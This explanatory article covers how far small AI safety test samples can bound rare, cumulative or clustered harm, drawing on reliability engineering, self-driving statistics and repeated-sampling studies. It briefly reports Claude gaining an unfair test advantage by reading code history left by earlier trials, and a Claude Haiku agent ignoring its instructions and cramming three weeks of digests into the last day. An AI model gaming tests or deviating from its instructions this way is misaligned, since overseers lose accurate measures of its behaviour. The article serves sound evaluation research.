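# What short AI test samples can show about rare and cumulative harm

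## Harm rates, exposure and what a test sample measures

Before releasing an AI system, developers test it and count how often it does something harmful in a sample of trials, typically a few hundred or a few thousand short ones. After release, people may use the system billions of times, and some will leave it running for days or weeks. Anyone who has to judge the release wants to know how much harm this use will cause, and the test sample is a large part of the evidence.

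Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares AI tests to early drug approvals, which rested on small trials in which nobody had observed harm. After failures such as thalidomide, the medical profession began to require trials large enough to support the claims based on them, but nobody concluded that trials were worthless. Kaur argues that AI tests also have value because they support some claims, though not others, and that simple arithmetic can often show which.

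### Test episodes

An agent is an AI system, today usually a large language model with software around it, that can take actions such as running commands, editing files or sending messages, then read the results and choose its next step. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines terms for testing agents. A task has defined inputs and criteria for success. Each attempt at a task is a trial, and testers run several trials because the output varies. A grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, scores either the transcript (the full record of what the agent wrote and did) or the outcome (the state in which the agent left its environment). The two can differ, as when an agent writes that it has booked a flight but the database holds no reservation.

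An episode is one trial of a system, run from a fresh start to a fixed end. The fresh start keeps one trial from affecting the next. Anthropic advises testers to begin every trial in a clean environment, because leftover files or exhausted memory can make several trials fail together. In some of Anthropic's own tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the history of code changes left by earlier trials. Trials that influence each other provide less information than the same number of independent trials. Their effective sample size is the number of independent trials that would provide as much information. In an extreme example from Kaur, an expert who sends a model a hundred hostile prompts, choosing each based on the last reply, has run one trial.

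*E-Commerce Bench* (2026) calls a benchmark (a standard test set) episodic if it defines a terminal state, so that the run stops once the agent meets its goal. A few such runs are long, and one benchmark the paper lists keeps an agent in a single environment for 12 to 72 hours. But according to *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026), most benchmarks still give the agent a short task in a small closed world, which makes results easier to reproduce and compare.

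Controlling the computing setup also matters, because an agent's score depends partly on the computer it runs on. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, Anthropic found a gap of 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and the fewest resources. Scores from agents with different time limits aren't directly comparable either, because the time limit in effect changes the test.

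Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) point out in an OpenAI study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, that testing an unreleased model on live systems could cause the very harm that testers want to forecast, such as a leak of sensitive information. The alternative is a safe copy of those systems, which is hard to build because a typical agent run can involve hundreds of calls to outside tools, many of which depend on or change things beyond the conversation. Longer runs require the copy to include more of these things.

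### The gap in scale

Kaur examined eight widely used test suites and found between 250 and 2,100 prompts in each. AdvBench and HarmBench, the two most cited collections of adversarial prompts, contain 520 and 400 prompts. Teams that build their own agent tests often start with even fewer, and Anthropic's guide recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks.

Deployment involves far more messages than testing. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, counted 2,627 million messages a day on ChatGPT's consumer plans in late June 2025, up from 451 million a day a year earlier. The count excludes business accounts. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) gives no newer message count, but it reports more than 1 billion users in August 2026, up from 700 million in July 2025, so the traffic has presumably grown. Even at the 2025 volume, ChatGPT received as many messages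 in a tenth of a second as there are prompts in the largest of Kaur's eight suites.

Thousands of test examples can easily miss a rare dangerous behaviour that appears over billions of queries. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* sets out to address this problem. Williams and colleagues replayed real conversation openings to a new model before release, which gave them far larger samples than an ordinary test suite. Yet they note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. (The chance is about 10 percent.) At ChatGPT's 2025 volume, a failure that occurs in one message in 10 million would happen about 260 times a day.

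Test runs and real runs also differ in length, though less uniformly. Most agent use is brief. Anthropic reported a median of around 45 seconds for a single turn of work by Claude Code, its coding agent, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 in January 2026. By July 2026, OpenAI was describing models that run for hours, days or even weeks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of one such model produced failures that the company's existing pre-deployment tests had not captured, and that OpenAI paused access while it built new tests. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) puts typical production runs at ten times the length of the runs that benchmarks mostly sample.

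In *ReLiveGym* (2026), a test environment that replays weeks of real events, an agent built on Claude Haiku had to deliver a daily digest. It worked normally for a week, then slept for three weeks and tried to submit all the remaining digests on the final day, contrary to its instructions. The lapse was harmless, but a half-hour test, or even one that ended after six days, would have missed it. This was a single run, so it doesn't show how common such lapses are.

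### One record in three units

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 independent episodes of an agent, each lasting half an hour and containing 50 actions, and the graders find no harm in any of them. This result is a clean sheet, meaning a record with no observed failures. The developer then deploys the agent to run continuously at the same pace of 100 actions an hour, first as a single copy and later as 1,000 copies.

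Comparing the test with the deployment requires a measure of exposure, which is the amount of use over which failures are counted. Exposure can be measured in actions, episodes or agent-weeks, where an agent-week is one agent running continuously for 168 hours. The harm rate is the expected number of harmful events per unit of exposure. The table gives the exposure in each unit. Its last column gives the rate the developer would have estimated if the test had found exactly one harmful event, because the actual estimates would all be zero.

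| Unit | Whole test | One agent for a week | 1,000 agents for a week | Estimated rate after one harm in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 50,000 | 16,800 | 16.8 million | 0.002% of actions |
| Half-hour episodes | 1,000 | 336 | 336,000 | 0.1% of episodes |
| Agent-weeks | about 3 | 1 | 1,000 | about one event per 3 agent-weeks |

The same single event can be expressed as a failure in 0.002 percent of actions, an incident every three weeks from every agent, or what would be about 336 incidents a week across 1,000 agents. The rate sounds negligible only when it is stated per action. One deployed agent takes almost three weeks to match the exposure of the whole test, and 1,000 agents together take half an hour.

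Converting episodes into agent-weeks also assumes that an agent running continuously for a week behaves as it would in 336 separate half-hour episodes, each started fresh. The test cannot confirm this, because every episode stopped at the fiftieth action and the developer never observed the agent running for longer.

Published results are often unclear about the unit being counted. Kaur gives the example of Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Its model card (the document that accompanies a release) reported that 4 of 328 prompts had drawn a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't include the number of harmful responses. The rate per response is the relevant one for deployment because users receive responses, and readers can't calculate it from the published numbers.

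The rate also depends on what counts as harm. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies a measured failure probability by the expected number of queries to get the expected number of failures, assuming that queries are independent and conditions stay fixed. It does this for three definitions of failure. The narrowest counts only harmful output, the next adds any failure to refuse, and the broadest also adds gibberish. Kaur argues more generally that a harm rate describes a model together with a way of provoking it, a scoring rule, a threat model and a sampling method. Changing any of the last four changes the rate, even if the model stays the same.

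### What a 95 percent upper bound means

A test sample with no observed harms makes high harm rates implausible, but it does not show that the rate is zero. The usual way to express this is a 95% upper bound, a limit calculated by a method whose result falls below the true rate in at most 5 percent of repeated samples. When no harms are observed, the bound is roughly three divided by the number of independent tests. For zero harms in 520 prompts, Kaur gives a bound of 0.57 percent, or one in 174.

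A test with no harmful responses can be interpreted by calculating how often systems with different harm rates would produce that result. A system that caused harm on 0.6 percent of prompts would get through 520 of them without causing harm only about 4 times in 100, so the result is strong evidence against that rate. A system with a rate of 0.1 percent would do so 59 times in 100, so the result is hardly any evidence against the lower rate.

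It is tempting to read the result as a 95 percent probability that the system is safe. One trouble with this is that the bound concerns a rate, and a rate below it may be far from safe. If 0.57 percent of ChatGPT's messages in June 2025 had led to harm, that would have been about 15 million a day. (Ordinary messages are mostly nothing like AdvBench's hostile prompts, so this is an illustration of size only.)

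The other problem is that the 95 percent describes how the procedure performs over many repetitions. A probability about one particular system also requires a belief held before the test, which Kaur expresses as prior odds. Suppose the system's true harm rate is either 1 in 1,000 or half that. Finding no harm in 520 prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77. Someone who began at even odds then gives the higher rate a probability of about 44 percent, while someone who began at nine to one in its favour gives it 87 percent. Both can correctly quote the same upper bound. Someone who had considered every rate from 0 to 100 percent equally likely could say after the test that the rate has a 95 percent chance of being below about 0.57 percent. Few people start from that belief about a real product, and even then the statement would be about a rate.

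All of this applies to prompts like those in the test. The test distribution is how often each kind of situation occurs in the tests, and the deployment distribution is how often each occurs in real use. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) observe in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a score predicts performance on other tasks from the same set, but real tasks do not come from a standardized set.

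### Frequency, accumulation, clustering and severity

The developer with 1,000 clean episodes has four questions to answer about the agent's risk: how often it causes harm, how likely at least one harmful event is over long use, how many harmful events might happen together, and how bad they would be.

The harm rate measures only how often harm occurs. Cumulative risk is the chance of at least one harmful event over a stated exposure, and it can be high even when the rate is low if the exposure is long. Calculating cumulative risk from the harm rate requires some knowledge of the hazard, the instantaneous rate of failure at a given point in a run, given no failure so far. If the hazard is constant, an hour on an agent's sixth day is as dangerous as an hour on its first. If the hazard rises during the run, half-hour episodes sample only the period when it is lowest.

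Neither figure measures how many failures happen at once. Two fleets of 100 agents can have the same long-run harm rate of one event per 100 agent-weeks, so that each fleet averages one event a week. If the agents in one fleet fail independently, about 63 percent of weeks have at least one event, and weeks with more than three are rare. In the other fleet, failures have a shared cause, meaning one condition that makes many runs or copies of a system fail together. For example, a faulty update might arrive in one week out of 100 and make every agent fail once. The cumulative risk for any given week is then only 1 percent, but the bad week has 100 failures.

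Severity is the amount of damage that one harmful event does, whether in money, lost records or injuries. Two agents may have the same harm rate even if one deletes only a file that has a backup and the other deletes the backup as well. In many fields, accidents vary greatly in size, and statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when very rare, very large events account for much of the total damage. In that case, a record of several hundred small incidents may give a poor estimate of the average loss, because the largest events may not have happened yet. The developer's 1,000 episodes contain no incidents, so they provide no measurements of severity.

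## How many failure-free tests bound a low failure rate

After 1,000 half-hour episodes without harm, a developer can calculate how high the agent's harm rate might still be. Suppose that every episode has the same probability p of causing harm and that the episodes are independent. One episode is harmless with probability 1 − p, so n episodes are all harmless with probability (1 − p)^n. A test of 1,000 episodes would therefore find no harm about 4 times in 100,000 if p were 1 percent, and about 37 times in 100 if p were 0.1 percent.

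The 95% upper bound is the failure rate p at which n test episodes have exactly a 5% chance of producing no failures. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 1,000 episodes, the bound is 0.299%, or one harmful episode in 334.

Taking logarithms gives an approximation that is easy to compute mentally. The equation becomes n × ln(1 − p) = ln α, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p is about −ln α divided by n. Since ln 0.05 is −2.996, the bound is about 3/n at 95% confidence, and it is about 4.6/n at 99%. Kaur traces the 3/n version, known as the rule of three, to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The approximation slightly overstates the bound, but the error matters only in tiny samples. For 20 tasks without a failure, the smallest suite that Anthropic's guide suggests starting with, the rule gives 15% and the exact formula gives 13.9%.

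Solving the same equation for n gives the number of failure-free tests needed to lower the bound to a chosen rate. The last column below assumes half-hour episodes and 1,000 copies of the agent tested at once.

| Upper bound on the rate | Clean tests at 95% | Clean tests at 99% | Time at 95%, 1,000 copies in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | half an hour |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 1.5 hours |
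| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 15 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 | 6 days |
| 1 in 1 million | 3.0 million | 4.6 million | 2 months |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 46 million | 1.7 years |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 461 million | 17 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion | 171 years |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more failure-free tests, while bounding the failure rate at a tenth of the level takes ten times as many.

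The same multiples appear in IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic control systems. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a table from one of the standard's advisory annexes. For a protection system that acts only when something else goes wrong, the table lists 300,000 failure-free demands at 95% confidence, or 460,000 at 99%, to meet the strictest safety level. For software in continuous control at that level, it lists 3 billion failure-free hours.

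### When the tests find a failure

The bound also works when some tests fail. After k failures, the Clopper-Pearson method finds the failure rate at which the probability of k or fewer failures is 5 percent. With k = 0, it reduces to the formula above. For rare failures, it is easiest to work with the expected number of failures, m, which is the failure rate times the number of tests. The probability of no failures is e^(−m), which falls to 5 percent at m = 3.0. The probability of at most one failure is e^(−m)(1 + m), which falls to 5 percent at m = 4.7. For at most two failures, the probability falls to 5 percent at m = 6.3.

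To bound the rate at 1 in 1,000, a developer therefore needs 2,995 tests with no failures, about 4,740 with one failure, or about 6,300 with two. If one of the 1,000 half-hour episodes had caused harm, the estimated rate would have been 0.1 percent and the upper bound 0.47 percent.

The tester has to fix the number of tests in advance. Someone who plans 2,995 tests, sees one failure and then continues to 4,740 in the hope of seeing no more has two chances to pass. A system whose true failure rate is 1 in 1,000 would pass this procedure 7.6% of the time, which is more than the 5% that 95% confidence allows.

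Repairs cause a larger problem. Daniels and Tudor compare a system that ran for 10,000 hours without failure with one that failed ten times in 10,000 hours, where programmers fixed each failure. Neither system has a known defect at the end, but Daniels and Tudor would expect the second to keep failing in new ways. They conclude that any failure restarts the count. That is stricter than the mathematics requires, since the Clopper-Pearson bound allows for failures if testers count them and leave the system unchanged. Once someone changes the system, however, the earlier tests apply to a different system. For a language model, such changes would include further training to remove a behaviour found in testing.

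### The 3X/T rule

A bound on the failure rate also bounds the expected number of failures. After exposure T with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/T, so the bound on expected failures over a later exposure X, measured in the same unit, is about 3X/T. After 1,000 episodes with no harmful events, the developer can bound the expected number of harmful events at about 0.3 for the next 100 episodes, 3 for the next 1,000 and 30 for the next 10,000.

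The rule also shows how much testing a planned use requires. To lower the bound on expected failures to 0.1, T has to be 30 times X. Testers can run that many tests for a system with a short working life, but not for a popular one.

Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, compare three products to show how much the required failure rate depends on exposure. A nuclear plant's emergency shutdown system might face two demands a year for 30 years. With a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 per demand, it has a 94 percent chance of never failing in those 60 demands, and 2,995 failure-free tests would support that rate. A flight-critical system on 400 airliners makes 3.6 million flights over 30 years, and would need a failure rate of 1 in 100 million per flight to have a 96.5 percent chance of never failing. A critical system in a car model that sells a million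 units makes 3 billion trips, and even at one failure per billion trips it would have only a 5 percent chance of never failing. ChatGPT's consumer plans received nearly 3 billion messages a day in June 2025.

The rule holds only if the failure rate is constant and the tests are independent and representative of use. Tests that share a cause of failure provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests. Daniels and Tudor challenge the assumption of a constant rate with the example of a program that adds one to a counter each time it runs. The counter can reach 65,535, but on the next run it returns to zero and the program gives a wrong answer. A tester who runs the program 65,535 times sees no failure and calculates an upper bound of about 1 in 22,000 on the failure rate. That bound is correct for the long-run average, which is one failure in 65,536 runs, but it is useless for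 forecasting the next run, which is certain to fail.

They also object to treating a million copies run for an hour each as equivalent to one copy run for a million hours, because the first test provides no evidence that any copy can run for two hours. The developer's half-hour episodes have the same weakness when used as evidence about a week of continuous running.

### How much evidence a clean sheet provides

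Kaur calculates that a model causing harm on 1 prompt in 1,000 would have a 73 percent chance of completing StrongREJECT, a set of 313 adversarial prompts, without a harmful response. Even on the largest of the eight suites Kaur examined, which has 2,100 prompts, the chance would be 12 percent.

A run of 520 prompts with no harmful response multiplies by 0.77 the odds that the harm rate is 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 2,000. This factor is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the result at the higher rate (0.594) divided by its probability at the lower rate (0.771). Kaur compares these two rates because developers often claim that a new model has halved some rate of harm. A ratio of 1 would mean no evidence either way, so this result barely distinguishes the improved model from the old one.

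The probability of exactly one harmful response in the same suite is 31 percent at the higher rate and 20 percent at the lower, a ratio of 1.54. One harmful response is therefore somewhat stronger evidence for the higher rate than none is for the lower, though this comparison depends on the two rates chosen. The table, calculated from Kaur's figures, shows how each result from 520 prompts changes the odds in favour of the higher rate.

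| Rates compared | No harm observed | One harm observed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 against 1 in 200 | divides by 13.7 | divides by 6.8 |
| 1 in 200 against 1 in 400 | divides by 3.7 | divides by 1.8 |
| 1 in 1,000 against 1 in 2,000 | divides by 1.30 | multiplies by 1.54 |
| 1 in 10,000 against 1 in 20,000 | divides by 1.03 | multiplies by 1.95 |

In the top row, a model that fails on 1 prompt in 100 should have failed about five times, so even one observed harm favours the lower rate. Observing no harm would be very surprising for such a model. In the bottom row, both models would almost always pass, so a pass does little to distinguish them, but a single failure nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate.

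One observed harm and a set of tests with no harms carry equal weight as evidence at a rate of 1.33 in 1,000. At lower rates, the observed harm carries more weight. When the comparison is with half the rate, the two results carry equal weight at about 0.69 divided by the number of tests, or about 1 in 1,440 for the developer's 1,000 episodes.

A few hundred tests without a failure are strong evidence that a failure isn't common, and many failures that matter to users are common before developers fix them. Bertolino and Strigini give two examples from spaceflight. The Space Shuttle's software first arrived with a bug that would upset synchronization at start-up more than 1 time in 100, so 299 realistic tests would have had at least a 95 percent chance of exposing it. The guidance system of the Ariane 5 rocket had a defect that was certain to destroy the mission, and one realistic test would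 have revealed it.

How much evidence a decision needs depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Kaur considers a regulator who starts with even odds that a model is unsafe and regards releasing an unsafe model as 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. Failure-free tests must then divide the odds that the model is unsafe by 100. That takes 915 prompts if the failure rate of concern is 1 in 100, 9,204 if it is 1 in 1,000, and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000.

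Showing that one model is safer than another is even harder. A tester needs about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is 23 percent. Kaur assumes the harm rates in these calculations because few developers publish measured ones, but under any plausible assumption, 500 prompts would be too few for a failure that happens once in 10,000.

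### Ultra-reliable software

Engineers faced the same arithmetic when computers began to fly aircraft. The most quoted requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion operating hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this isn't excessive. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

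*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, calculates how long it would take to check such a rate by running the system until it fails. At one failure in a billion hours, a single unit runs for about 114,000 years on average before it fails. The paper's table uses a stricter requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, for which the average wait is 1.14 million years with one unit and 114 years with 10,000. Waiting for one failure gives only a crude estimate of the rate. By the rule of three, bounding the rate at one in a billion hours takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years on one unit.

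They allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested quickly, because the tests then cover years of use in a short time. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, the testing time under the stricter requirement falls to 16 days. Some embedded software comes close to this. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes an automated setup that ran 320 tests a second on each processor core. On 32 cores, the 4.61 million failure-free tests needed to claim a failure rate of at most one in a million at 99% confidence would take under eight minutes. Ashmore is much less hopeful about software that runs continuously, where the requirement becomes 4.61 million hours. Short chatbot replies are closer to the quickly tested software, and long agent runs are closer to the software that runs continuously.

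Debugging doesn't solve the problem either. Repeatedly testing a system and fixing its bugs makes it more reliable, and statistical models can extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to six experimental programs. The last bug programmers would have to remove to meet the stricter requirement would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini attribute this to the order in which faults are found. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. After the 40th failure in tests of one command and control system, the total test time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure, and after the 130th it was 70 times. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution.

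Their best-known result concerns a system that has run for a time T without failing. Suppose an observer initially treats every possible failure rate λ as equally plausible. After the failure-free run, the plausibility of each rate is proportional to e^(−λT), the chance that a system with that rate would have lasted that long. Averaging the chance of surviving a further time X over all rates, weighted by their plausibility, gives T/(T + X). When X equals T, this is one half, so a failure-free run has only an even chance of being followed by another as long. For example, an observer must see a billion failure-free hours to have even odds of a billion more.

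For the developer, this means an even chance that the next 1,000 episodes include at least one harmful one, and a 91 percent chance that the next 10,000 do. The even chance is an average over all possible failure rates. The chance of another T episodes without a failure is only 5 percent at the rule of three's upper bound of 3/T, because that is the worst rate that the test hasn't excluded.

Littlewood and Strigini concede that assuming complete ignorance is unrealistic. They think this matters little, because changing the details wouldn't remove the gap of several orders of magnitude between the reliability that practical testing can show and the reliability that aircraft need.

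### The driving-miles case

Kalra and Paddock later applied the argument to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report. They asked how far the cars would have to drive to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. To estimate the death rate to within 20 percent, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles over about 400 years, with some 96 deaths. At the time of the report, Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

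Google's programme became Waymo. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026. They were adding about 50 million miles a quarter, so the total has presumably passed RAND's figure.

But RAND's figure was for a record with no deaths. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a news report based on federal crash records, describes a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. The benchmark counts deaths regardless of blame, so it includes this one. One death raises the requirement to 4.7 expected events, or about 435 million miles, and a second would raise it to about 580 million. Clubic notes that Waymo still doesn't have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately.

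Injuries are far more common, so the mileage is enough to compare injury rates. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* gives Waymo's rate as 0.42 injury crashes per million kilometres, against 2.34 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the whole distance, that is about 180 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020. Waymo reports 95 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, a reduction of 55, which implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The 95% upper bound for 3 observed events is 7.8, far below 58, so chance can't explain the gap.

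Waymo's result could still have other explanations. The company made the comparison itself, and it raised the human injury figure by 32 percent to allow for unreported crashes. The comparison covers parts of five urban areas where it rarely snows, and it excludes motorways. It also combines driving from 2019 to 2026. The software has presumably changed many times in that period, and by Daniels and Tudor's standard those changes would have restarted the count.

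A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, supports the general result. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the study covered about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was 4 percent higher than that of human drivers. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) relays a different objection, that human-driven cars include old ones, so the comparison may mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking.

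RAND's arithmetic has held up after ten years. Waymo accumulated its 271 million miles largely by carrying passengers on public roads, so most of the evidence about injuries arrived after release, and the evidence about deaths is still incomplete. An AI developer can gather usage data much faster than a car company can, but it too will get most of its evidence after release if the failure is too rare for its tests to detect.

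### Prior belief in place of tests

Strigini defends RAND's conclusion in a mailing-list exchange quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. He writes that the long wait follows if failure-free mileage is the only evidence of safety. That condition limits the conclusion, because engineers usually know something else about a system before they test it, such as how it was built or how its predecessors performed. Bayesian statistics can take that knowledge into account.

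Littlewood and Strigini express prior belief about the failure rate with two numbers, a and b. After T hours without a failure, the chance of another X hours without one is ((b + T)/(b + T + X))^a. If a is 1, b has the same effect on this chance as T, so a prior belief with b = 100,000 counts as much as 100,000 hours of failure-free testing.

Concluding from a short test that a system is ultra-reliable requires strong prior belief in its reliability. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who has seen 1,000 failure-free hours and wants to conclude that the system has an even chance of running another million hours without failure. In one of the most favourable cases they examined, the observer already had to put that chance at 46 percent before the test, so the 1,000 hours raised it by only four percentage points.

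A different kind of prior belief can support stronger conclusions. Bertolino and Strigini consider the probability that a program has no faults, which they call the probability of perfection. A faultless program never fails, so the chance that a program runs without failure for any given length of time is at least its probability of perfection, whereas under a constant failure rate, however low, that chance falls toward zero the longer the program runs.

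Suppose an engineer believes there is a 90 percent chance that a system has no fault and a 10 percent chance that it has a fault that causes a failure in 1 test in 10,000. The system then completes 10,000 tests without a failure. A faultless system would be certain to do this, and a faulty one would do it with probability 0.9999^10,000, or about 0.37. The probability that the system has no fault is now 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.37), or about 96 percent.

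The tests removed more than half of the doubt, but most of the confidence came from the prior. The same tests would have raised a starting confidence of 50 percent to 73 percent, and one of 10 percent to only 23 percent. The prior still makes a very large practical difference. Without it, 10,000 clean tests allow up to 300 expected failures in the next million uses, whereas the tests and the prior together give a 96 percent chance of no failures.

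The result also depends on the assumed fault, as the table shows for the same 90 percent starting belief.

| Clean tests | Probability of no fault, if a fault would fail 1 test in 10,000 | Probability of no fault, if a fault would fail 1 test in 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 90.9% | 90.0% |
| 10,000 | 96.1% | 90.1% |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | 90.9% |

An engineer may be able to justify the 90 percent but not a choice between these columns. Conservative Bayesian inference uses only the part of the belief that the engineer can defend and assumes the worst about the rest. Here, the engineer states only that the system has no fault with probability 90 percent, and the method assigns the remaining 10 percent to the failure rate that makes the forecast as bad as possible. Bishop, Bloomfield, Littlewood and colleagues published an early formal treatment of such conservative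 claims in 2011.

The worst case is a failure rate between the extremes, because the tests would have exposed a very high rate and a very low rate does little damage over a limited number of uses. If the forecast covers another 10,000 uses after 10,000 clean tests, the worst case is a fault that causes a failure about once in 13,900 uses. The probability of at least one failure is then 2.6 percent, far below the 50 percent that follows from complete ignorance, and calculating it required no guess about the fault.

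The advantage shrinks as the exposure grows. The worst-case probability of failure is 7.3 percent over 100,000 further uses and approaches 10 percent as the exposure increases without limit. In that limit, the conservative forecast equals the prior, because the worst fault is too rare for the tests to have had any real chance of finding it. With this method, testing can improve a short forecast, but almost all the assurance for an agent that will run billions of times comes from the prior 90 percent.

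The conclusion therefore depends on the basis for the 90 percent figure. Bertolino and Strigini think that figure plausible for a program that does something very simple, such as comparing a sensor reading with a threshold, in a few lines of heavily checked code. It may also be plausible for one specific failure if a formal proof excludes it. They doubt that anyone could claim it for large telephone exchanges or popular word processors. Even in the plausible cases, they want statistics on how often similar programs proved faultless, and they note that nobody was collecting them. British nuclear guidance, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, instead ruled out claims of a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 per demand for safety-critical software, whatever the evidence.

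A large neural network meets none of these conditions. It is far more complex than a few lines of code, and nobody can write a complete specification of harmful behaviour for a proof to exclude. Strict perfection may not make sense for a language model that chooses its words at random from a probability distribution, since almost any text then has some chance of appearing. The calculation still works if "no fault" becomes "a rate too low to matter over the planned exposure", but someone then has to justify the claim that the rate is that low.

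A strong prior is easiest to justify when it concerns the software around the network. If an agent has no credentials for the payment system, a short and well-checked access rule may justify 90 percent confidence that the agent can't send money, whatever the model does. The claim covers only that harm, and it fails if the agent can get credentials some other way. Evidence from inside the network, such as interpretability research on what its components compute, might eventually support broader claims. Kaur lists interpretability findings among the kinds of evidence for which there is still no calculation of how much they should change belief.

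Earlier models can also provide evidence. Under Littlewood and Strigini's assumptions, if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, the expected chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successful models, the expected chance for the eleventh would be about 92 percent, provided that each of the ten really met the required failure rate and that the eleventh is the same sort of product. Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of similarity even for conventional software, where an engineer can at least list the lines that changed, whereas retraining a neural network can alter millions of its internal values at once.

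Within months of a release, AI developers have an enormous record of use, which aircraft makers lacked. Suppose a previous model completed 10 million episodes without a harmful event, and that somebody would have noticed one. If a developer counts each of those episodes as one-hundredth of a test of the new model, they add up to 100,000 clean tests, and the 1,000 new episodes hardly matter. At one ten-thousandth each, they add up to 1,000 tests, no more than the new episodes provide.

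## Estimating rare failures from fewer tests

A tester who records only whether each answer was safe can't tell how likely a harmful answer was. Suppose a language model refuses two dangerous requests, each sent once. It might comply with the first once in 20 attempts and with the second once in a billion, but the tester would record both as passes. If the tester could measure these probabilities, they could learn much more about a large deployment from a small set of queries.

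Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* defines a query's elicitation probability as the probability that one output sampled in response to it shows a particular behaviour. The harm rate for a population of queries is the average of their elicitation probabilities, so a few very risky queries can account for most of it.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

The most direct way to measure an elicitation probability is to send the same query many times and count the harmful answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, using the 313 requests in StrongREJECT without adding tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. They first collected each model's greedy answer, which it produces by always choosing the most probable next token (a word or part of a word). They then sampled 10,000 answers to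 each request, letting the model choose tokens at random according to their probabilities. Another model judged whether each answer was harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

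For Llama-3.1-8B, the count rose from 5 requests to about 230. One harmful answer in 10,000 is enough to put a request in the last column, so the model may have refused that request nearly every time. Greedy answers also did not distinguish Llama-3.1-8B from Qwen2.5-7B, although the two differ by ten percentage points after repeated sampling.

Broadwater (2026) reports the same pattern in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*. Four models performed similarly when each prompt received one to three answers, but their failure rates differed substantially when Broadwater sampled the same prompts repeatedly. Reducing the randomness didn't eliminate failures. In calibration runs, about 5.5 percent of outputs failed at temperature zero, where a model is supposed to always choose the most probable token, compared with 7.6 percent at temperature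 one.

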